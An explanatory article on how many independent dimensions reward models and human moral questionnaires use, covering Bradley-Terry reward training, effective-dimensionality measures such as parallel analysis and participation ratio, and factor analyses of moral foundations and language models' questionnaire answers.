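# How many independent dimensions learned reward models use to represent human values

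## How a reward model scores text and how its dimensions are counted

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that predicts how much people will like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. Developers use this method because many qualities that people want in a response, such as kindness in a condolence letter, have no formula, but most readers can say which of two responses has more of them.

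Readers judge text on several grounds. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the influences on a reward model's single score, along with the annotator's culture and even the interface the annotator used. The number of dimensions in a learned model of human values depends on how many of these considerations affect the score and whether the model represents them separately. A careful researcher could answer 1, 3 or 4,096 for the same network without miscalculating, because the question doesn't specify what to count or how.

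### Training on comparisons

Each training example holds a prompt, two responses and a record of which response the annotator chose. The annotator may be a person or another AI system. Most reward models turn these records into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the combined strength:

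P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number. So the model writes each strength as an exponential, p = exp(r), and lets r be the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the form that developers use:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and a single score means nothing on its own. Scores for different prompts are not comparable either, because training only compares responses to the same prompt.

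The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is about 0.05 when the network scores the chosen text three points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 3.05 when it scores the rejected text three points higher. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

Developers rarely build the network from scratch. They start from a pretrained language model, the backbone, and attach a small linear layer, the reward head, that produces a score where the original model would have predicted the next word. The backbone processes the prompt and the response and yields a long list of numbers at the final token (a token is a word or a piece of one). That list is the embedding, written h. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that often serves as a backbone, it has 4,096 entries. The reward head is another list of 4,096 numbers,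 w, and the score is

r = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The constant b drops out of every comparison.

### From the score to the policy

Once the reward model is ready, its scores guide the training of the policy, the language model that people will eventually use. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) describes a common training method that works on groups of responses. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, eight in the paper's experiments, and the reward model scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get its advantage. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A penalty limits how far the policy can drift from a reference model as training raises its score. The penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler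 divergence between the two models' outputs, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Suppose four responses score 9, 9, 7 and 3. The average is 7, so the advantages are 2, 2, 0 and −4. The two responses that scored 9 get the same advantage even if one scored well for accuracy and the other for length and courtesy, because the policy update doesn't use anything else the reward model computed about them.

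### The last step is a projection

The dot product w·h measures how far the embedding h extends in the direction of w, multiplied by the length of w. It reduces a 4,096-dimensional embedding to a single number. Two embeddings get the same score if they differ only in directions perpendicular to w, and there are 4,095 independent directions of this kind.

Suppose an embedding has three entries, for accuracy, courtesy and length, and the reward head is w = (3, 1, 0.5). An accurate, curt and very short response with the embedding (3, 0, 0) scores 9. A much less accurate but polite and long response with the embedding (1, 2, 8) scores 3 + 2 + 4, which is also 9. All three attributes affect the score, but w fixes their relative weights. In every response, one unit of accuracy adds as much to the score as three units of courtesy or six of length.

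The last step adds up the embedding's entries using fixed weights, so the trade-off between any two entries is the same for every text. Trade-offs between qualities of the text can still vary with the prompt, because the backbone that produces the embedding is nonlinear. For example, the same blunt phrase may change the courtesy entry a great deal in a condolence letter and hardly at all in a bug report. The backbone has to make any such adjustment before the last step, which outputs only the sum. Some reward models compute several named scores before combining them, which moves the merging to a later stage.

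*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward head w as a vector representing a preference and derives how training changes it. Let z be the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's. Each comparison moves w in the direction of z, scaled by 1 − σ(w·z), which is large when the current prediction is wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. If the backbone stays fixed, training builds w from these differences. When the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be both more accurate and longer, the updates move w toward both accuracy and length, and those comparisons alone cannot separate the two.

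There is direct evidence that the projection discards useful information. Li and colleagues used an existing reward model's embeddings to correct its scores, moving the scores of responses with similar embeddings closer together. Policies trained on the corrected scores gained up to 6.3 points on Arena-Hard and 8.27 on AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks in which a strong language model judges answers to open-ended questions. Measuring similarity by the scores instead of the embeddings produced almost no gain, and shuffling the embeddings among the responses made results worse than no correction. Using the policy's own embeddings produced part of the gain, so some of the benefit comes from similarity of meaning alone. The rest suggests that the reward model's embeddings contain information about preferences that its scores lack. The experiments did not try to measure how many dimensions that information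 has.

A richer embedding does not fix every failure of a single score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses to one prompt. Response A has one feature, B has a different feature, and C has both. As a group, annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. Such a loop can arise even when each annotator has a consistent ranking.

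If an embedding records only A's feature, A and C have identical embeddings, so any reward head must score them equally and predict an even split, although the annotators favour C by two to one. This loss comes from merging A and C, and a better embedding repairs it. If the embedding records both features, all three responses can have different scores, but the score differences around the loop (A minus B, B minus C and C minus A) must add up to zero. To match the annotators, each difference would have to be log 2, about 0.69, for a total of 2.08, so no single score can match them, however many entries the embedding has.

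Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the training loss splits exactly into these two parts, one from distinctions the embedding misses and one from preferences that form loops, which no single score can order. Making the embedding finer never increases the loss from missed distinctions, but it also never reduces a lower bound on the loss from loops. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often smallest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The real-data experiments used sentence encoders, which are much simpler than a fully trained reward model, so the best number of dimensions there is weak evidence of the best number for a modern backbone.

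### Five objects to count

Disagreements about the dimensionality of learned values often come from people counting different objects.

One count of dimensions uses only the attributes in the data, without a reward model. An attribute is a nameable property of a response that people may value or dislike, such as honesty, safety or length. Suppose raters mark 1,000 responses on 20 attributes, producing a table with 20 columns. The count is the number of independent patterns of variation in those columns. If the honest responses in the sample are nearly always the helpful ones too, those two columns together contain little more information than one. A different sample of responses or list of attributes could give a different count.

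Researchers can also count directions in the embedding by running many responses through the backbone, collecting the vectors h, and finding how many directions account for most of their variation. This count covers everything the backbone encodes, including topic, language and style, and much of that may be orthogonal to w and have no effect on the score. Luo and colleagues instead use the difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings for each comparison, which removes much of what the two responses share because they answer the same prompt. Another method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a particular attribute from the embedding. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) builds a benchmark of this kind for six preference dimensions chosen by the benchmark's designers. A successful probe shows that an attribute is present in the embedding, but not that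 the reward head gives it any weight.

To count the attributes that independently affect the score, a researcher has to change one attribute while holding the others steady and check whether the score changes. Statistics on the scores alone can't provide this count, because a single number varies along only one dimension. The count can be lower than the number of attributes in the data for two reasons. The backbone may represent two attributes along the same direction, so no choice of w can weigh them differently. Or the attributes may have separate directions, but w is nearly at right angles to one of them, so that attribute has almost no separate influence on the score. Both are cases of dimensional collapse.

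The size of a component's contribution to a reward model's score is a poor guide to how much that component controls the score. Each layer of the backbone adds its output to a running total, so the score splits exactly into one signed contribution per component plus a constant. Nadaf (2026) uses this split in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, and compared the contributions with the effects of swapping a component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response. Over about 695 pairs per model, the average rank correlation between a component's contribution and how far the swap moved the score was −0.26 for one widely used reward model and −0.03 for another. Components with large contributions were no more likely than others to matter when changed, presumably because later layers respond to the change and other pathways compensate for it. Counting the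 large contributions therefore does not give the number of independent causes of the score.

A fourth quantity to count is the number of dimensions along which people differ. A standard reward model has one w for everyone. If each person had their own w, this quantity would be the number of directions needed to describe how those vectors vary from person to person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this form, in which all users share K basis rewards and each user has K weights that set how much each basis reward counts. The number of dimensions can differ greatly from the number of attributes. It is zero if everyone weighs the same twenty attributes identically, and one if the population is divided into two camps with opposite tastes, since one camp can have positive weights and the other negative weights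 on the same dimension. The count also depends on whether the model allows negative weights. On an artificial population, Eldagla and colleagues found that one basis reward with signed weights predicted choices as well as two basis rewards in a method that allows only non-negative weights.

The last object is description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete specification of something. People often confuse it with the number of directions, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose a single direction in a backbone tracks sarcasm. Stored at 16 bits per entry, a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions takes up 8 kilobytes. Those 8 kilobytes only identify a direction in a network that already distinguishes sarcastic sentences from sincere ones. That ability is stored in the backbone's roughly 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at the same precision. Both figures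 are upper limits, since a better encoding might be shorter and most of the backbone deals with other things. Still, the number of bits needed to specify sarcasm depends almost entirely on whether the receiver already has the backbone.

A finding that "good" and "bad" behaviour lie along one direction in some model would show that the model has a compact way to refer to a judgment whose content lies elsewhere in the weights, not that human values are simple. Something simple can also have many dimensions. For example, a one-line program can generate a cloud of random points spread equally over all 4,096 dimensions of a space.

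### Measures of effective dimensionality

After picking an object, a researcher needs a rule for counting its dimensions. Most rules begin with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes a table with one row per observation and one column per variable, for instance one row per response and one column per entry of the embedding. It finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a guide to statistics for genetic data, defines the principal components as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in decreasing order of their eigenvalues. The covariance matrix records how each pair of variables varies together. Each eigenvector is one of PCA's directions, and its eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The full list of eigenvalues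 is called the spectrum.

If the data varied in only three directions, exactly three eigenvalues would be above zero, and the rank of the matrix would be 3. Real data varies a little in every direction, if only because of noise, so the rank is usually as high as possible and doesn't show how many directions matter. Effective dimensionality is an estimate of that number. Some methods count the eigenvalues above a threshold, while others use all the eigenvalues and can give a result that isn't an integer.

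Under the 90 per cent rule, the number of dimensions is the number of eigenvalues, added largest first, needed to reach 90 per cent of the variance. Some researchers use 80 per cent. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial on these methods, Del Giudice (2020) calls such thresholds simple and often arbitrary.

The Kaiser rule keeps every eigenvalue greater than 1. It comes from questionnaire research, where researchers first rescale every variable to a variance of 1, so the average eigenvalue is also 1. According to BPS's *Finding the magic number* (2008), the rationale is that a factor (a hidden variable that explains correlations among the answers) should account for at least as much variance as one question does. For a covariance matrix, where the variances differ, the equivalent is to divide all eigenvalues by their average before applying the rule.

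Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, explain why the Kaiser rule counts too many factors in practice. Even if all variables are unrelated, chance correlations in a finite sample push about half of the eigenvalues above 1. Eigenvalues from pure noise fall roughly between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ is the ratio of variables to observations.

Parallel analysis accounts for this noise. The researcher generates many random datasets with no structure and the same number of rows and columns as the real one, then computes the eigenvalues of each. The researcher goes through the real eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps them until one fails to exceed a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. Braeken and van Assen describe parallel analysis as the current gold standard for choosing the number of factors.

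The participation ratio works without a cut-off. Convert the eigenvalues λ into shares of the total variance, p = λ / Σλ, and compute

participation ratio = 1 / Σp² = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the result is n. If one of those n eigenvalues is then made slightly smaller, the result falls slightly below n, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls the measure softer than the rank.

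Entropy effective rank uses the same shares and a different formula:

entropy rank = exp(−Σ p log p)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the variance spreads over the directions. Its exponential, like the participation ratio, equals n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. In other cases it is higher than the participation ratio. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives this inequality. The participation ratio squares each eigenvalue's share of the variance, which makes small shares negligible, but those shares still add to the entropy. A long tail of small eigenvalues can therefore make the exponential much higher than the participation ratio, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) notes in a study of how varied language models' answers are.

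Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* defines the entropy measure on the singular values of a matrix, so the result depends on which matrix is used. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, while those of the centred data table are, up to a constant, the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots reduces the ratio between large and small values, so using the data table always gives an equal or higher count. Two papers can therefore report different effective ranks for the same embeddings solely because they used different matrices.

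### A worked spectrum

Suppose the covariance matrix of five variables has the eigenvalues 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. These add up to 10, so their shares of the total variance are 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent. Dividing each eigenvalue by the average of 2 gives the rescaled spectrum 3, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

| Measure | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser rule | of the rescaled values, only 3 is greater than 1 | 1 |
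| Parallel analysis with 100 observations | noise reaches about 1.5; only 3 exceeds it | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 100 / (36 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) | 2.4 |
| 90 per cent rule | 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 out of 10 | 3 |
| Entropy rank on eigenvalues | exp(1.158) | 3.2 |
| Entropy rank on singular values | exp(1.487) | 4.4 |

The same five eigenvalues can give any answer from 1 to more than 4, depending on the rule. Some of these counts also change easily. The second eigenvalue exactly equals the average, and if it were slightly larger, the Kaiser rule would return 2. The 90 per cent rule meets its threshold exactly. A threshold of 80 per cent would give 2, and one of 95 per cent would give 4.

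Parallel analysis is the only method in the table that takes the amount of data into account, which matters a lot for embeddings. With 4,096 columns and 10,000 comparisons, γ is about 0.41 and pure noise produces eigenvalues up to 2.7 times the average, so a Kaiser count would include many directions that are only noise. With 550,000 comparisons, as in the collection Luo and colleagues used, that maximum falls to about 1.2 times the average.

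Small samples inflate the count under Kaiser's rule but lower the continuous measures. Sampling error makes large eigenvalues too large and small ones too small, so more of them exceed Kaiser's cutoff. It also makes the spectrum look more uneven than it is, so the participation ratio and the entropy rank come out too low. Del Giudice warns that when two groups differ in size, the smaller one will show lower dimensionality for that reason alone, and recommends correcting the eigenvalues before comparing groups. Random measurement error, by contrast, raises the effective dimensionality because it weakens the correlations between variables.

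Parallel analysis misses real factors when they correlate strongly with each other and only a few variables measure each one. Braeken and van Assen give formulas that show the size of the problem. If eight questions measure two unrelated factors, with four questions strongly tied to each factor (a loading of 0.8), the two leading eigenvalues are both 2.92. If the factors correlate at 0.6, the eigenvalues become 4.46 and 1.38. If the loadings also drop to 0.4, they become 1.86 and 1.10. With 100 respondents, noise alone can produce an eigenvalue of about 1.65, so parallel analysis misses the second factor even though it is real. This is a problem for research on values because honesty and helpfulness could easily be related in this way in people's ratings of chatbot responses.

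The results of PCA also depend on how the data are scaled and centred. With a covariance matrix, the variables with the largest variance dominate, while a correlation matrix gives each variable the same weight. PCA normally subtracts the average first. For chosen-minus-rejected differences, that average is the typical shift from a rejected response to a chosen one, so subtracting it removes information about what people prefer.

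None of these measures depends on w. They describe how much the embedding varies along each direction, but a direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the score. The variance of the score is the sum, over all principal directions, of the eigenvalue times the square of w's component along that direction. In the worked spectrum, suppose w has a component of 1 along the first direction, 4 along the fifth, and zero along the rest. The first direction contributes 6 × 1 = 6 and the fifth contributes 0.5 × 16 = 8. The fifth direction, which the 90 per cent rule would have discarded, therefore accounts for more than half of the variance in the score. A safety attribute that rarely varies in ordinary conversations but has a large weight in the reward head would follow this pattern.

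A statement such as "this reward model has three value dimensions" is incomplete without saying what was counted and how. Researchers could find three factors in annotators' ratings and 200 directions in the embeddings of the same responses, and both counts could be right. Two studies that each report three dimensions may have counted unrelated things.

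## How many factors appear in human moral judgments

Psychologists usually count the dimensions of human morality by looking for patterns in people's answers to questionnaires. They have reported one, two, three, five, six, seven, 10 or 19 dimensions, depending on the questionnaire and the analysis. Most of these counts come from factor analysis, which infers a small number of factors from the correlations among many answers.

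### From answers to factors

Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, used factor analysis to test a theory that morality has seven domains. They asked 1,392 British adults to respond to 154 survey items on a scale from 0 to 100. Some items asked how much people agreed with a moral judgement, such as "You should always put the interests of your family first". Others asked how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone kept something that wasn't theirs, is to deciding what is right or wrong. Many items were nearly redundant, so the researchers kept 42, three of each type for each domain.

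The next step is to compute the correlation between every pair of columns. If people who put family first also tend to value loyalty to their group, those two items correlate positively. Correlations don't depend on the items' average ratings. An item that everyone rates at 90 can't correlate with anything, however much people care about it.

Extraction then treats each answer, in standard units, as a weighted sum of factors plus a remainder e that belongs to that item alone:

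answer = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + e

The weights λ are the loadings. Two items that each load 0.7 on the same factor should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they load on different factors that correlate at 0.3, the items should correlate at 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.15. Software estimates the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. PCA has no separate remainder for each item, so its components mix what an item shares with other items and what is unique to it.

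The researcher also has to choose how many factors to extract, usually by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data. Curry and colleagues found seven such factors in the relevance items and seven in the judgement items.

Rotating the factors' axes changes the loadings but not the correlations they imply, so the loadings are not unique. Researchers pick the rotation that is easiest to interpret, with each item loading strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Some rotations allow the factors to correlate. Rotation affects how researchers name the factors but not how many there are. After rotation, every item in the British data loaded most strongly on the domain that Curry and colleagues had written it for.

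A stricter test, confirmatory factor analysis, fixes in advance which items belong to which factor and measures the mismatch with the data. The mismatch is a statistic χ², which in a correct model should be about as large as the model's degrees of freedom, df. Two indices turn it into a grade:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of people, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no items correlate. A good model has a low RMSEA (commonly below 0.06 or 0.08) and a high CFI (commonly above 0.90 or 0.95). In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) fitted a five-factor model to the answers of 2,039 British adults and got a χ² of 4,752 with 395 degrees of freedom, which gives an RMSEA of 0.074. The CFI was 0.724, well below both limits, which means the model removed about 72 per cent of the baseline's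 excess mismatch.

### Five foundations, later six

The five factors in that model come from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. They proposed that cultures build their moralities on a few intuitions available to all humans. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has six items for each foundation.

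Graham and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) in 2011 with answers from 34,476 people, mostly in Western countries. A model with five correlated factors fitted the data better than the other models they tried, with an RMSEA of 0.046 but a CFI of only 0.824. Curry and colleagues point out that the exploratory analysis of the same data, which did not assign items to factors in advance, suggested two factors.

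*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MFQ-2, a revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that splits fairness into equality, the wish for equal shares, and proportionality, the wish for rewards to match contributions. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most psychology samples.) The researchers cut 116 new items to 36 in stages, with final data from 3,902 people in 19 countries. The correlation between equality and proportionality averaged only 0.21 across those countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. If the two were combined into a single fairness score, two people with the same score could want opposite things from a tax system.

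The other boundaries are less sharp. Four of the 36 items load more strongly on authority than on their own foundation, including a loyalty item about sports teams that loads 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority. Atari and colleagues told the software to extract six factors, so their analysis shows that six work well but does not show that six is the best number.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

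Curry and colleagues derive their seven domains from game theory. In their theory, morality-as-cooperation, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of living together, and each type of problem should produce its own domain. The seven are family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. Care and purity are excluded because neither corresponds to a particular type of cooperation.

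The seven factors reappeared in a second sample, of 469 Americans, but only for the relevance items. For the judgement items, parallel analysis supported five factors, as group loyalty merged with reciprocity and heroism merged with deference. The same Americans completed the MFQ, which yielded two factors for relevance and four for judgement. The same rule thus gave seven, five, four or two factors for one group of people, depending on which items the researchers analysed.

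### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied what people treat as guiding principles in their lives, a broader question than how they make moral judgments. In 1992 he described ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. His main method was multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that those with similar patterns of answers lie close together. The values form a circle on this map. People who give high priority to one value tend to give high priority to its neighbours, as with conformity and tradition, and low priority to the values across the circle.

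Two axes summarise the map. One runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), and the other from conservation to openness to change. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values, using data from 6,059 people in ten countries. The finer division did not add an axis, so the ten values, the 19 values and the two axes all describe the same structure.

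Schwartz's method and the MFQ also score ratings differently, which affects the number of factors. Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, because some people rate everything highly. Each person's corrected scores then add up to zero. If k such scores have equal variance, their average correlation must be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.11 for ten values. This rules out a general factor that raises all the scores together, and some values must correlate negatively with others. The standard MFQ scoring doesn't make this correction, so a general factor can appear there.

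### One general factor or two broad ones

Many researchers reduce the five foundations to two broad factors. Care and fairness form the "individualising" factor, which concerns protecting individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity form the "binding" factor, which concerns holding groups together. Political research relies heavily on this split because liberals in the United States put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weight all five foundations more evenly. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*, a 2025 study of dishonesty between groups, averages three MFQ-2 foundations into one binding score.

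The split is clear in the United States, where Atari and colleagues found two almost separate clusters in the MFQ scores of 262,629 people, using a method that groups scores by how closely they are connected. The same method found one cluster among the six MFQ-2 scores in 16 of their 19 countries and two in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. Peru's second cluster paired equality with purity. A single cluster means that the six scores are connected, but each could still measure something different.

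Items from different foundations can correlate nearly as strongly as items from the same one. *Testing Extended Parallel Processing Model in the Korean COVID-19 Context* surveyed Koreans and averaged all 20 items of a short MFQ into one morality score. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.91 for this score and 0.65 to 0.78 for the separate foundations. Alpha rises with the number of items, so this comparison favours the longer scale. Converting the alphas into average correlations, with r = α / (k − (k − 1)α) for k items, gives roughly 0.39 between items of the same foundation and 0.33 between items of different ones in this sample.

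A general factor may reflect how people answer questions as well as their morality. All MFQ items are scored in the same direction, so a person who tends to agree with any statement will seem to care about everything. Zakharin and Bates could not separate this habit from real differences in moral concern. Their best model includes such a general factor and a political "tilt" factor, which raises answers about fairness and harm while lowering those about authority and purity. It also includes the two broad factors, two factors for the item formats, and seven foundations, with loyalty split into country and clan, and purity separated from sanctity. That makes 13 hidden variables for 30 items. The model fitted well in Britain (CFI 0.964) and passed the same test in three further samples, but its CFI was only 0.932 among 452 Chinese students.

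A model like this can fit both a general factor and seven specific ones to people's answers. Researchers who report a single factor have often dropped the items that did not fit it. For example, *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning* used one item for each of Curry's seven domains and obtained a well-fitting general factor after dropping fairness and property.

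Kurt Gray and colleagues defend a different kind of unity in their theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people condemn an act to the extent that they see it as harming someone. On this theory, people judge an "impure" act wrong because it seems harmful. Counting factors can't settle whether the theory is right, because it concerns the process inside one mind, while factors describe how people differ. If everyone judged by harm alone but people disagreed about whether insulting a flag or breaking a religious rule hurts anybody, their answers could still show separate factors for loyalty and purity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence on humans as graded, since studies often recover several dimensions but the dimensions correlate.

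### The items limit the answer

Factor analysis can't find a factor that the questionnaire's items don't measure. The MFQ has no items on bravery, so it could not have produced Curry's heroism factor. In *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, Harper and Rhodes (2021) added nine items about liberty to the MFQ and gave the expanded questionnaire to 428 British people. Their analysis found a liberty factor made up entirely of the added items.

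The number of factors in Harper and Rhodes's study also depended partly on their judgement. Parallel analysis indicated five factors, but the fourth had only two items, both of which also loaded on the first, and the fifth had three. They kept three factors, which they named traditionalism, compassion and liberty, and said they had departed from the parallel analysis to get a simpler and more coherent measure.

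The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Loyalty usually looks like a conservative concern because the questions mention one's country. Harper and Rhodes cite an experiment by Voelkel and Brandt in which liberals endorsed loyalty strongly when the question was about a labour union. A factor that seems to be about loyalty may partly reflect attitudes toward the groups the questions mention.

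The way researchers choose items also favours clean factors. Curry and colleagues kept items that correlated well with the rest of their intended domain, and Atari and colleagues discarded 14 of their last 50 because they loaded on more than one factor. This improves the questionnaire but removes items that involve several concerns at once, as many real moral problems do. Both teams collected new samples, which guard against chance results but can't show that the list of domains is complete. In *Moral molecules*, Curry, Alfano and colleagues describe "at least seven" types of cooperation and treat morality as a system in which simple elements combine, and seven elements already allow 21 different pairs.

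### Poor fit in some countries, and the replies

The five-factor model has fitted poorly in many places. Zakharin and Bates list earlier results with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.679 for Swedish students, 0.681 for South Korean students, 0.749 for a representative sample in Finland and 0.829 for one in New Zealand. Atari and colleagues had earlier compared Iran with the United States and found that the five-factor structure did not hold across the two countries, so a given score on a foundation did not mean the same thing in both.

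Defenders of the theory reply that five factors usually fit better than one or two even where the fit is poor, as in New Zealand and Turkey, so poor fit is not evidence for a simpler morality. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the structure held across 30 societies on a short form of the questionnaire, although the loadings differed between Western and other samples. According to Zakharin and Bates, those good fits, with a CFI of 0.94, came from the 15 relevance items alone. Haidt and colleagues have long said that their central claim is pluralism, the view that morality is more than one thing, and that the number five is open to revision. That position protects the theory from the poor fits, but it also means the theory does not predict a particular number of factors.

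The low CFI values are partly due to the index itself, which measures how much a model improves on a baseline that treats the items as uncorrelated. MFQ items correlate weakly, so the baseline is not very wrong and a model has little room to improve on it. In Zakharin and Bates's British data, a five-factor model with a respectable RMSEA of 0.05 would still have had a CFI of only about 0.87. Weak correlations can't explain CFI values near 0.7, however.

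| Items and sample | Structure | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ, 34,476 people online | five factors | 0.824 | 0.046 |
| MFQ, 2,039 British adults (Zakharin and Bates) | two factors | 0.699 | 0.076 |
| Same people | five factors | 0.724 | 0.074 |
| Same people | seven foundations and six broader or format factors | 0.964 | 0.032 |
| MFQ-2, 19 countries pooled (Atari and colleagues) | six factors, each item free to load on all | 0.979 | 0.024 |
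| MFQ-2, 19 countries compared | six factors, same structure in each | 0.896 | 0.052 |

The three-factor model of Harper and Rhodes falls in between, with a CFI of 0.87 and an RMSEA of 0.07. Zakharin and Bates (2024) give these figures in *Correction*, having first mislisted the model as a five-factor one. The best-fitting models in the table are also those with the most free parameters. Zakharin and Bates estimated 232 parameters for their 13-factor model and 100 for the five-factor model, though they tested the 13-factor model on people whose answers they had not used to build it. Five factors describe MFQ answers better than two, but neither description is close to complete.

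### Judging cases and making trade-offs

People who endorse a moral principle do not always apply it. In both of Curry's samples, people's relevance and judgement scores correlated moderately for most domains, but not for fairness and property. Someone may call fairness highly relevant to morality and still reject a particular statement about how to divide things. The gap between people's general values and their conduct is wider. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* compared answers to the MFQ and Curry's questionnaire with what people did in everyday life, and found that the general values predicted little of that behavior.

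Other instruments are based on concrete acts. In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as an alternative to the MFQ, people rate how serious a violation is instead of how relevant a principle is. In *Separate and unequal*, a 2026 study, participants read about behaviour such as a man's failure to help a relative, then said how willing they would be to tell him a secret, take his advice or share a car with him. These judgements of the person differed according to the moral domain of the behaviour. Such differences are between acts, so they can exist even if all the participants agree with one another.

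Dilemmas can bring out another set of dimensions. In the Defining Issues Test, people read five dilemmas, including ones about a famine, a cancer patient and a public demonstration, and rate 51 considerations that might decide them. The test's designers sort these considerations into three styles of reasoning: personal interest, maintaining social norms, and principles that go beyond existing norms. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* compares a model with these three factors against one that adds a general factor. These factors are ways of reasoning, so a count of three can't confirm or refute the five foundations, which are concerns that people reason about.

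Ratings also leave out trade-offs between values. Two soldiers may both give care and authority the highest rating but respond differently to an order to turn away refugees, because they would give up different amounts of one value for the other. With six values there are five independent trade-off rates, and a questionnaire in which respondents never have to choose between values measures none of them directly. A reward model has to set these rates because its last step adds everything into one score.

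### Factor analyses of language models' answers

Researchers have recently given human questionnaires to language models and analysed the answers as they would people's. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports the results of giving 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models in the questionnaire scores. It tracked how far a model attributed conscious experience to itself, which the questionnaires were not designed to measure. This shows that a human questionnaire can measure something different when a model fills it in. It is not evidence that models have a one-dimensional morality, because the questionnaires cover psychological differences in general.

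A questionnaire written for language models gave a less compact result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) analysed 240 items about the models' own conduct. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, but the researchers judged that too many and kept five, which together explained 31.2 per cent of the variance and included deference, verbosity and boldness. Another reason to distrust the 19 is that parallel analysis assumes independent rows, while the 375 rows here came from 25 models answering 15 times each. Differences between the averages of 25 models can span at most 24 dimensions.

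The number of factors also depends on which model answers. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) used several models to generate answers to a questionnaire about how students manage their learning, which has five intended scales. Seven factors best described GPT's answers. Five best described Claude's, but not the intended five, because three of the scales had largely merged into one.

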